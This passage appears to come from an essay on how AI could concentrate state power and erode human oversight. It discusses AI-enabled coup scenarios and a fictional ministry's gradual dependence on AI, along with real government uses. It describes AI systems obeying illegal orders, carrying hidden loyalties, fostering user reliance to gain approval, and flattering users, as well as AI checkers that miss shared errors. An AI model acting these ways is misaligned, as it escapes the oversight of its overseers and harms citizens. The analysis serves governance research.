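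A ruler who fears a revolt can therefore try to please people by providing more of these goods, or make it harder for them to organise by providing fewer. If a crackdown cut citizens' output by a quarter, a government that gets 80% of its revenue from their taxes would lose 20% of its revenue, while one that gets 10% from them would lose only 2.5%. Revenue from AI would make repression cheaper in the same way.

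Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They measured public goods with an index of civil liberties, radio ownership, general strikes (as a sign of freedom of assembly) and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They treated the threat of revolution as growing when demonstrations, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had become more common over five years. When the threat was growing, extra oil revenue or aid worth 10 percent of GDP reduced public goods by about a fifth of a standard deviation in countries with the smallest coalitions, but had no significant effect in countries with large ones.

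Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call their measure of the threat primitive. They also count strikes as evidence of both freedom and a threat, although their results were similar when they used civil liberties alone. The effect on political institutions was small too. In countries with relatively small coalitions, oil exports worth 10 percent of GDP reduced coalition size by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

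### Democracies that found oil late

The finding about large coalitions fits Ross's observation that large oil discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain and the United States. In his model, an oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per head was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Part of this difference comes from the form of his equation, in which the same discovery raises a poor country's oil share by much more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's test is better evidence that institutions protect a country, because it lets the effect of oil vary with the size of the coalition.

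Norway already had competitive elections and independent courts when its oil income arrived, so its politicians had to win votes to decide how to spend the money. A democracy might do as well with AI income if it settled how to tax and share it while its citizens still had bargaining power. But we cannot tell from Norway, or from other oil-producing democracies such as Britain and the United States, what would happen to a democracy that could manage without its citizens. Most people in all three countries still worked and paid taxes, and people staffed the army, the police and the ministries. These countries also relied less on oil than Kuwait did. Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13 percent of GDP in 1995, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait, and neither Britain nor the United States was among the 25 countries most reliant on oil.

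AI revenue would resemble oil revenue in that a few companies with few workers could produce a great deal of it. But governments would find it harder to keep, because an oil field can't move. *Position* points out that multinational AI companies can transfer their intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. A government that relied on these companies would have to keep them willing to pay taxes. If AI companies sold mainly to people at home, the government would also have some reason to make sure those people had money to spend. That reason would weaken if the companies came to sell mostly to each other.

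The largest difference between oil and AI concerns force. Oil money can hire more police officers, but they can still refuse orders or change sides. AI systems could both generate the money and do the policing. The record of oil states therefore probably understates the danger for countries with weak institutions, and it gives little evidence of how much pressure strong institutions could withstand.

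Sharing out the proceeds from AI doesn't solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people live on payments from the state, the old relation between taxation and representation reverses, because people depend on the government for money instead of funding it. If a levy on AI systems' holdings funded the payments, for example, whoever controlled the payments would have power over everyone who received them.

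### An AI workforce loyal to one person

Even rulers who no longer needed the public have needed people to carry out their orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could end that dependence. An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one leader over the law or the institution it works for. Human staff are rarely this loyal, because a leader has to earn their allegiance and can lose it.

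Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who plans a coup has to persuade people who could report him, but a leader whose machines all obeyed him would not. He might not need to automate the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

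In Forethought's military scenario, tension with a rival power is rising and officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations, even if nobody was planning a coup when they arrived.

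In the scenario about government, a popular president announces AI systems for the whole executive branch and demands that they prioritise presidential directives, with minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts, under pressure, allow the plan. The president can then make full use of legal powers that earlier governments lacked the staff to exploit, for example by enforcing minor laws against opponents while ignoring the same offences by friends. No civil servant is left to delay an order or leak it to a newspaper. Forethought is especially worried about bodies whose job is to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

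These stories are illustrations, and they assume AI systems far more capable than those of early 2025. Forethought doesn't expect systems to obey leaders blindly by default, and it expects any that armies and governments use to be closely scrutinized. In both stories, other powerful people let the change happen, though some of them have strong reasons not to. A general who helps replace the army with robots gives up what made him worth rewarding, and a new ruler could later replace even the people who helped him take power. Supporters who understood this would resist while the ruler still needed them.

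Whether generals could successfully resist being replaced by AI depends on how the change happens. If a ruler announced that he would replace all his generals next year, they could act together. If he automated one unit at a time, each general might prefer to cooperate and keep his own post longer. In wartime, a general who objected would also have to explain why the country should fight with weaker weapons than its enemy.

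### Putting the law before the leader

Forethought proposes that government AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it, even the head of state. Developers could write this rule into their contracts with governments and into their model specs, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave and that developers use in training it. Armies would divide control of their AI systems so that no single person could direct enough of them to stage a coup. An order might have to pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, and judges might be able to veto it.

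If AI systems reliably refused illegal orders, they could restrain a ruler better than human soldiers do. A plotter can bribe soldiers, threaten their families or convince them that everyone else has already joined. The AI systems would not give way to bribes or threats. To use the state's force in a way the law did not already allow, the ruler would first have to change the law, which would bring parliament and the courts back into the decision.

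People disagree about the law most fiercely during a coup. Suppose a president loses an election and declares it void. The highest court upholds the result, and the president's lawyers reply that the court has exceeded its powers. An AI system that puts the law first has to decide whose account of the law to accept. Its developers could tell it to follow the court, but then whoever controls appointments to the court also controls the army. They could tell it to do nothing until the dispute is over, but that leaves the president in power in the meantime.

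A leader could also use AI to write legal justifications good enough to convince the systems. According to Forethought, military AI systems in 2025 only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for staying within the law. Under the new rule, a system would sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insisted was legal. Many people would hesitate to trust a machine with that judgement, and a system that refused too often would be little use in a war.

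Even AI systems that obeyed the law perfectly would replace only part of the check that human staff provide. Soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse orders that are legal but cruel, and a ruler with a loyal parliament can make many cruel things legal. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal. Developers could train the systems to refuse immoral orders as well, but whoever decided which orders counted as immoral would gain power over the state.

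Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. It argues that they would still help, because some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and because other powerful people would defend rules that already protected them. A government also can't change a supplier's contract by itself, although it could press the supplier to agree. These protections work best if they are in place before the AI systems are, since a parliament has much less to bargain with once the army no longer needs people.

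### What the ruler needs instead

The ruler in the earlier example may no longer need 10,000 supporters, but he still needs the work they did, such as collecting taxes, watching the borders and guarding the palace. He now relies on AI systems for that work, so he needs them to keep obeying him, and he needs the data centres and electricity that keep them running.

In selectorate theory, anyone who could switch the systems off or change whom they obey becomes an essential supporter. If fifty engineers can do it, the ruler has a coalition of fifty, and each of them can ask for a lot. He could replace the engineers with AI systems too, but he would then depend on systems that nobody around him could repair or correct. He would also have to trust that they were not secretly loyal to someone else.

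A ruler who replaced his staff with AI systems would also lose the protection that Weber's rulers got from rivalry among their officials. Copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake or follow the same hidden instruction, and the ruler would have no rival officials to warn him.

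## How an official comes to depend on AI systems

A government could end up in that position without anyone planning it. Suppose that a finance ministry in an imaginary country has 3,000 staff and a capable minister, who has to present a budget every autumn. The ministry buys an AI system and gives it more of the work in five steps:

1. Information: the system selects and summarises what the minister reads.
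2. Options: it drafts the choices she picks from.
3. Execution: it carries out her decisions.
4. Verification: the ministry uses another AI system to check its work.
5. Exit: the people who used to do the work have left, so going back would be slow and expensive.

A real ministry might take these steps in a different order or stop after the second.

### Five steps in one ministry

About 600 reports reach the ministry every week from tax offices, hospitals, banks and regional governments. Forty analysts used to read them and argue about which ones mattered. Now an AI system reads them all and gives the minister a six-page summary each morning. She knows more than before about most subjects, but she can't see what the system left out.

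In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) finds a precedent in Tang China. After a major rebellion, the emperors wanted to get orders to their commanders faster than the regular civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, which let them influence his decisions without falsifying anything. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, it could no longer affect that decision.

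An AI system can have the same effect without any motive. Many systems search an archive by scoring how closely each document resembles the question and passing on only the few that score highest. If the minister asks about regional debt, a hospital's letter about unpaid suppliers may score too low to reach her, even though it describes the same problem.

In the second year, the finance minister asks for ways to save 2 billion. The system drafts three complete packages, with legal text, a speech and answers to likely critics. Niu compares this with the Ming dynasty, whose first emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for himself. No emperor could answer so much paperwork alone, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could still reject a reply, but then he had to work out a better one from scratch. The finance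 minister can approve a package in an afternoon, but if she wants a land tax that the system didn't suggest, her staff need three weeks to design it. She will probably ask for an option of her own when she feels strongly and otherwise choose from the system's list.

In the third year, the system starts sending out tax assessments and paying pensions and grants. Payments that took three weeks now take a day. The ministry then uses this speed to redesign income tax, adjusting each household's tax every week for changes in its pay, rent and number of children. Most households like the new tax. But clerks with paper forms could never have run it, so even if the ministry had kept all 3,000 clerks, it would have to change the law to go back to them. Officials may also keep the right to correct individual cases but rarely manage to use it, as Niu says happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

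Someone has to check the system's work. An inspector who checks 20 assessments a day would need about 450 years to check 2 million, so the ministry buys a second AI system to check them. An inspector could have done part of this job by checking a random sample of 1,000 assessments. That would take 50 working days and, if about 2 percent were wrong, would show the error rate to within a percentage point. Sampling works for assessments because each has a right answer. To check a ten-year revenue forecast, an inspector would have to produce a rival forecast, and soon few people in the ministry know how to do that.

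How much the second system helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 40,000 of the 2 million assessments are wrong. A checker that misses one error in ten leaves 4,000, while one that misses six in ten leaves 24,000. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found many shared errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

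Some wrong answers are tempting to everyone, so models can share more errors than random choice would produce even if they have little else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models and still found more shared errors than chance would produce. They also measured how differently the models write, using a compression program to detect patterns shared by two models' answers. The excess of shared errors was about half as large among the pairs that differed most as among the most similar pairs. A ministry could therefore choose a better checker by testing candidates against its main system than by just buying from another company, though the link between writing differences and shared errors was modest and might not hold for tax assessments.

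By the eighth year the ministry has 300 staff. The minister discovers that the system has underestimated hospital debts for years, and she wants to stop using it. She has the authority to do so, but pensions are due on Friday and the budget in eight weeks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation can have both the authority and the physical means to switch a system off and still be unable to manage without it. Many of the ministry's former staff have retired, and few young people have learned the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills as soon as they think machines will take over, so the shortage of skilled people could begin before the machines are ready.

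### When advice becomes dependence

The ministry becomes unable to manage without the system at the exit step. The system can steer the minister much earlier, because even the morning summary affects what she thinks about. But while the analysts are still there, she can ask them what they would have told her.

One test of dependence is whether the ministry could pay pensions and produce the next budget if the system stopped working tonight. The answer may differ by task. The ministry depends on the system for the weekly income tax from the third year, when nearly all its staff are still there, but even in the eighth year the minister could write her own speech.

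Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how a person comes to rely on advice in the first place. In each round the person does what the adviser says with probability *ε*, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance then changes according to

*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ),

where *η* is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and *δ* is how quickly it fades. Suppose the minister begins by following the system in 10 percent of cases, and that *η* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.01 per month. She follows it in 48 percent of cases after one year and 67 percent after two, and the figure levels off at about 83 percent. If the messages then stopped building reliance, it would take almost six years to fall by half. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for ministers.

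Oberman's main result concerns an adviser that earns a reward for the user's approval in each round. Over a short series of rounds, the adviser does best by answering well. Over a longer one, it gains by first making the user more reliant on it, much as a shop might sell cheaply at first to win regular customers. In one worked example, the best strategy changes when the series goes from fifteen rounds to sixteen. A ministry that tested a system in short sessions could therefore miss behaviour that would appear over years of use. The model doesn't cover the loss of human skill, or people who listen to advice and then make a different plan of their own.

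### What drives each step

The minister accepts the summaries because she has more to read than she has time for. She accepts the drafts partly to save time and partly because other ministers bring complete proposals to cabinet, and hers would look thin beside them. Execution and exit save money. If each employee costs 80,000 a year, cutting 2,700 posts saves 216 million a year, which she can spend on hospitals. If she kept the posts, she would have to justify spending the money on clerks instead of patients.

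The head of government may also want to replace civil servants who have power of their own. A civil servant who has run the tax office for twenty years has friends in parliament, remembers every minister's mistakes and can threaten to resign. Kulveit and colleagues note that an AI system under the government's control builds no such power base. But the Tang emperors' messengers had none at first either, and according to a history that Niu quotes, their office eventually had more power than the chancellor. A ruler who removes a powerful person still needs someone to sort the papers, and whoever does so may become powerful in turn.

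Rivalry between states adds to the pressure to use AI at every step. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development and regulation to fall behind countries that give AI systems more power. A finance ministry also competes with its own taxpayers. If large companies use AI to find gaps in the tax code and the ministry's inspectors work without it, the ministry will collect less.

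*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will sensibly try to use less of it. People then lose practice and their judgement gets worse, which strengthens the case for handing more of the work to AI, until nobody can effectively challenge the result.

### Could a minister refuse?

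David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks refusing to use AI systems will not work for long. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he predicted that politicians would become "passthroughs" for AI systems and would at first serve voters better as a result. He expects candidates to promise to keep humans involved, and governments of every party to drop these promises because keeping them would put the country at a disadvantage. He offered an argument for this forecast but no data.

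The argument that politicians must adopt AI combines two claims, that those who refuse will lose office and that their countries will fall behind. Voters may not know or care how a ministry writes its budget, and they seldom remove a government because a neighbouring country processes tax returns faster. States can also survive for decades with inefficient administrations. A slow pension office wastes money and annoys people, but a rich country can afford it. The pressure is much stronger in war, where an army that reacts too slowly may lose within weeks. In *Will AI turn voters into livestock?*, an opinion piece for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, Mari-Liis Jakobson argues that democracy was never mainly about finding the most efficient solution, and that people can still choose how much authority to give AI.

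The minister could also accept only some of the help, using the summaries but having her own staff draft the options. If the summaries provide most of the benefit, she loses little by stopping there. Duvenaud is right only if the later steps bring large gains of their own and rivals or voters punish a government that goes without them.

Researchers could test the claim that competition forces officials to delegate everything to AI by comparing similar regional governments that adopt it at different times. They would look at whether early adopters forecast revenue more accurately and collect tax more cheaply, and whether leaders who held back lost office more often. A well-run government might both adopt AI early and win re-election for other reasons, so the best cases would be those where something unrelated, such as a delayed contract, decided who got the system first. Researchers would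 also need to separate governments that use AI for advice from those that let it carry out decisions. If governments that stopped at advice did just as well, that would be evidence against the claim.

### Human staff and AI staff

Ministers depend on human staff too, but those staff disagree, compete with each other and sometimes resign or leak documents. Copies of one AI system give much less variety. If the errors of *N* advisers have an average correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth about

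*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent advisers. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found a correlation of about 0.70 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. More copies barely help, because with that correlation the formula can never exceed 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Mixing two families of models raised the figure to about 2.2, and giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, raised it to about 2. The researchers mostly used small models and asked them two-choice questions about common misconceptions, so the figures could be quite different for a ministry's work.

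In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about real events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people would be equivalent to about 3.6 independent forecasters. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently. The combined human forecast was much more accurate than any model's, but the models were already old, and newer ones may do better.

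Human staff can also fail together. Niu retells a story from the Qin court in which the powerful minister Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some kept silent, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. The emperor had many advisers, but most were too afraid to give him an independent account. An AI system doesn't fear for its career, but developers often train systems on people's ratings of their answers, and Niu cites research showing that such systems tend to agree with what the user already believes.

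In other ways AI systems are easier to control than people. The ministry can give its system the same budget problem a thousand times, changing only which party governs the region, to see whether the advice changes, but a human adviser would notice the repetition. The ministry can also record every document the system found and set aside, so an auditor could discover that the hospital's letter ranked eleventh when only ten went to the minister. If an analyst had put the letter at the bottom of a pile, nobody could reconstruct why. And if an update makes the advice worse, the ministry may be able to restore the old version in a day, while removing a senior civil servant might take months.

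To benefit from any of this, the ministry needs people who can design the tests, understand the logs and recognise a better replacement. With such people, it might control its AI system better than it ever controlled its civil servants. But it could easily lose them in the same round of cuts that removes the analysts.

A government may also hear less from outside about AI failures. Niu studied ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and found that as a country's public services became more digital, a public database became less likely to list any AI failure there in a given year. These governments may have had fewer failures, or fewer may have reached the public. Niu accepts that the data can't show which, and the clearest result comes from only six countries.

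### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out how people react. He accepts that these stories include feedback, but says that all of it makes matters worse. In his view, they describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, which rarely happens when technology changes people's lives. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines about twenty years later. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI.

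Jedlička expects similar conflicts over AI between people whose living depends on it and people who lose their jobs or their independence to it. He also expects countries to diverge because their laws and institutions differ. The European Union, for example, might protect workers more than the United States. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change the course of AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

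In the imaginary ministry, opposition would be weakest at the beginning. People are unlikely to protest against a six-page summary, and those outside the ministry may not know it exists. Analysts might object to losing their influence over the options, but few voters would join them. Execution would provoke more opposition because it affects jobs and household incomes. Tax staff could strike while the ministry still needed them, and large numbers of wrong assessments could lead to street protests. Such conflict could stop the process at execution or force the ministry to keep more staff.

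After exit, protest would be less likely to succeed, because even a government that wanted to give in would need time to rebuild the old ministry. Jedlička's account of lock-in helps explain the difficulty, since he notes that organisations often stay with a technology because of money already spent, established routines and the need to work with others, whether or not it is the best one available. The people who by then earned their living from the system would also defend it.

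Jedlička's critique gives good reason to doubt that every country will go through all five steps smoothly. It is weaker evidence that no country will, because the steps can still happen if public opposition comes too late or loses. He admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. He also thinks the gradual process could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are or say what conditions would produce each one.

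Differences between countries could also help. If one country kept human tax inspectors, its neighbours could see what that cost and hire its experts if their own systems failed. But this only works if the first country can bear the competitive pressure in the meantime.

### Keeping a way back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep the necessary expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. For the finance ministry, this could mean employing another 300 trained people as a reserve. They would cost 24 million a year, a ninth of what the ministry saved by cutting staff. If a serious failure would cost the country 2 billion without the reserve and 1 billion with it, the reserve is worth its price when the chance of such a failure is above 2.4 percent a year. A minister might still cut it, because she would get the savings now and a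 successor would probably face the failure.

Reserve staff who only wait for an emergency forget how to do the work. The ministry could have them handle a random tenth of its cases, which would keep them in practice and provide an independent check on the system. The households in that tenth would wait longer and might get worse decisions, and they could fairly ask why. Even then, 300 people couldn't run the whole ministry if the system failed, so the law would need a simple emergency rule, such as paying every pensioner the same amount as last month.

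Rehearsals would show whether the plan works. If the ministry switched the system off for a week every year, it might find that nobody has a certain password or can apply a certain rule by hand. Payments would be late that week, some would be wrong, and the opposition would blame the minister. She would be tempted to choose a quiet week in summer, which would show little about how the ministry would cope just before a budget. Rehearsing one department at a time would be less disruptive, but it could miss problems that arise when several departments need help at once. The ministry would also have to keep a simpler version of its weekly income tax that people could run.

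Parliament could also limit what the ministry may delegate. It might require humans to set tax rates, approve very large payments and write their own list of options before seeing the system's. These rules would slow the ministry down and sometimes lead to worse decisions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value is lost to such limits, the stronger the incentive to get around them, and that the limits work poorly if other countries don't adopt them. They expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

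In Oberman's model, a fixed limit on how often the adviser's messages decide what happens protects part of the person's power. Checking the adviser's influence only once, at installation, is not enough because that influence can grow afterwards. Clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes its reason to make the person rely on it, but the minister would then have to explain the history of her budget each time. Neither the limit nor the memory clearing recovers what the person lost through earlier decisions, so a ministry that had followed bad advice for eight years would still have the hospital debts to pay.

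## What officials now use AI systems for

Governments have begun to take some of the same steps as the imaginary finance ministry. By the end of 2026, officials in several countries had used AI systems to sort letters from the public, draft legal text, answer a president's questions and list targets for air strikes. These systems differ widely in how much of a decision they affect, and also in how easily officials could notice a bad result, reverse it and replace the system.

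Officials can use an AI system without depending on it. A minister who reads a machine-written summary every morning may manage perfectly well without it. The public cases also can't show how common each use is, because journalists write about unusual or embarrassing ones, such as a president consulting a chatbot, and governments announce the tools they are proud of. Routine uses, such as software that sorts a tax office's post, are rarely reported.

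### Sorting and summarising

In 2025 British officials used Consult, an AI tool built by the government, to help review submissions about an overhaul of the water industry. According to the government, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*).

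If 22 hours is the total for all the experts, they had about 1.6 seconds per response, so they must have checked only the themes or a sample. At one minute each, they could have read about 1,320 responses, or 2.6 percent. A random sample of that size, like the minister's spot checks, would probably miss a rare objection. If five engineers had written to warn about the same weak dam, the sample would have had about a one in eight chance of including any of their letters.

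Officials can still search the original letters, and people who think the government has ignored them can complain. Sorting the letters again takes little effort as long as ministers haven't yet acted on the result. The government could also go back to reading by hand. At five minutes a letter, 20 people would need a little under six weeks to read 50,000 letters.

That could change even if the government kept all its staff, because the public has AI too. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker about a British AI tool for objecting to planning applications. If such tools led to ten times as many letters, the same 20 people would need more than a year to get through them, and officials would have little choice but to use AI.

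The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and to spot ones that may be meant only to cause delay. An opposition can use amendments to make a government explain itself, so it would matter if the system put a serious proposal in the wrong group. Senate staff still compare the substance of the amendments, and a senator whose proposal had disappeared would have good reason to object. A member of the public whose letter was one of 50,000 is much less likely to find out what happened to it.

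### Drafting

Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup*, written for the New Statesman, that a British act of parliament contains text written by a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. His source is an unnamed official who works on AI in government. In April 2025, the Financial Times ran a headline about the United Arab Emirates planning to use AI to write laws, "in world first". The official and some colleagues were amused because they thought Britain had already done so, but they decided not to tell the public.

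Dunn concludes that AI is already writing British laws, but one official's account of text in one act is weak support for that claim. It is unclear from the account how long the text was, what it did or who checked it. Its legal effect is important because a definition of "vehicle" written by AI would matter much less than a power to detain people.

Parliament publishes bills before they become law, and members of both Houses can propose changes. They had the same chance to catch a mistake in this text as in any other, but they could look for the kinds of mistake that language models make only if they knew a model had written it. Parliament can amend the act, and Britain could easily stop using AI to draft laws right away because the government still employs professional drafters.

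The Emirati headline was about a plan, and it doesn't show that AI has drafted any law there or that ministers accept such drafts unchanged. If ministers did accept them unchanged, fewer people outside the government would be able to challenge the text than in Britain.

Stokel-Walker describes more modest uses elsewhere. New Zealand's office for drafting laws tested AI on first drafts of explanatory notes, which tell readers what each clause of a bill does. A busy member of parliament may read only the note, so using AI to draft it may not be much safer than using AI to draft the clause. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for new rules. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that a judge can strike down a rule if the department didn't follow the required procedures. Someone outside the department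 can therefore reverse a careless decision, but only after a lawsuit.

In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a flaw in gambling legislation. The flaw was costing the state about €2 million a month in lost tax. Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills. The tool was useful partly because it belonged to someone outside the government.

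### Advising

In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, cited an AI system, Gemini, in a political dispute. Kim Ji-yong, the head of a new agency that investigates serious crimes, had attended a cabinet meeting. Opposition politicians complained that this threatened the agency's independence, since it might have to investigate the president or his government. The next day Lee posted some of Gemini's answers under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026), the answers were that excluding the agency's head from cabinet meetings would contradict the law that places the agency under the president's authority.

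Opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves and got answers that suited them. One shared an answer that regular attendance was inappropriate, and another shared one that it could make the agency look less independent. Na Kyung-won, an opposition lawmaker, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The two sides had also asked different questions. Even if the law allows the president to invite the head of the agency, people may trust the agency less if he does.

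Lee's office said he had used AI only to check facts about the law, not to ask how to govern. But the answer he posted also dismissed the opposition's argument as unconstitutional and as sophistry, according to Segye Ilbo's *李 “수사 권한 기관 특별 취급하는 잘못된 인식 바로잡아야”*. The answer can't have been the reason for the invitation, because Lee had wanted the heads of investigative bodies to attend since January, and Kim had already been to the meeting when Lee published the post.

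Lee does not seem to have lost any control here. Anyone could check the answer against the law, his lawyers could have answered the same question, and he could stop inviting Kim whenever he liked. Kim came back the following week, according to The Korea Times' *Investigation body chief attends Cabinet meeting for 2nd time amid controversy* (2026).

Lee's private use of ChatGPT may matter more. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* reports that before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis. If he still does, ChatGPT affects what he knows before he forms an opinion, and his opponents can't examine the answers he doesn't post.

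In December 2025, US President Donald Trump privately sought advice from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spending hours asking it questions when he met Musk at the White House. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* relays this from an October 2026 TIME magazine report, which cited an official who was present. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the official, Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. US forces captured Maduro in January 2026.

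*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) points out that no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. Trump may already have made up his mind, or his intelligence agencies may also have told him that Venezuelans would celebrate. That prediction seems to have been right, since large numbers reportedly did. But a president considering such an operation needs to know much more than whether people will celebrate, and one correct prediction is little evidence that the next will be right.

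On 28 October, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, senior House Democrats, wrote to Trump about the report. They argued that the presidential records law covers what he and his staff ask chatbots and the answers they get, and requested a briefing by 11 November. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* lists their questions, including whether some conversations take place outside the White House's record-keeping systems, whether suppliers can read the conversations and whether anyone audits staff use of chatbots.

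An official replied through the press that the White House preserves all records the law requires, which leaves open whether it thinks these conversations are among them. The guidance for federal agencies is clearer. According to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the National Archives tells them to record their AI use and its results when they rely on it to make decisions.

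Without records, Congress can't find out whether a chatbot's advice was wrong or whether the president followed it. The decision would also have been nearly impossible to reverse once US forces had seized a foreign head of state. But Trump could easily have replaced Grok by asking his intelligence agencies the same question. An AI system could therefore steer an official who doesn't depend on it, if he trusts its answer when making an important decision.

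Dunn reports that British officials used AI to analyse departments' funding requests for the June 2025 spending review, the government's plan for public spending. He writes that foreign software now helps decide how much Britain spends on schools and hospitals. That may be true, but "analyse" could mean anything from adding up figures to ranking the requests. If the system ranked them, it would matter whether departments could see the ranking, because each has experts who could find mistakes in the analysis of its own request and a strong reason to look for them.

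### Minister Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, which is how a government chooses companies to build roads or supply hospitals. He promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption. Diella is attractive in Albania, which Rama has described as a country of cousins, because it has no relatives to favour and can't accept a bribe.

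The government does not seem to have transferred power to Diella, despite the title. El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes Rama's assurance that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella. The Albanian Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reproduces a later speech in which he said the government was only now ready to start building a new procurement system. Diella would keep a digital file on every business and help with technical requirements, cost estimates and the evaluation of bids. The agency's summary adds that humans would still make the decisions. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

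Rama also said in his speech that the share of procurement procedures in which the government negotiated directly with a company, without a competition, fell from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent in the most recent full year. Diella, the AI minister, did not cause this drop, since most of that period came before Diella was introduced.

If the new system works as Rama describes, officials will keep the final decision, but Diella will affect which requirements a tender contains and how a bid looks to the person who approves it. Losing bidders would have reason to look for mistakes, and courts could cancel a contract, but neither could do much without access to the system's records. Mistakes in the requirements would be harder to notice, because a company that never qualified to bid may not know why.

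People could also tamper with the system, because an AI system that can't take a bribe may still follow instructions from someone who has. El País reports that prosecutors put the head and deputy head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest in a corruption case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. These are accusations, and they don't show that anybody manipulated Diella.

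According to Pogled.info's *Каракас, промптът и Конституцията*, a Bulgarian commentary, the Japanese political party Path to Rebirth chose Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student, as its head after a heavy election defeat. He announced that an AI system was the real leader and that he was its assistant. This is weak evidence about political power, because leading a party doesn't give anyone the right to tax people or command soldiers. The party's members can also ignore the system, vote for another leader or leave.

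### Choosing targets in a war

The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir built for the Pentagon, is used in more stages of a decision than any of the systems above. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the system now combines satellite images, sensor data and information about troops, identifies possible targets and presents commanders with options for striking them.

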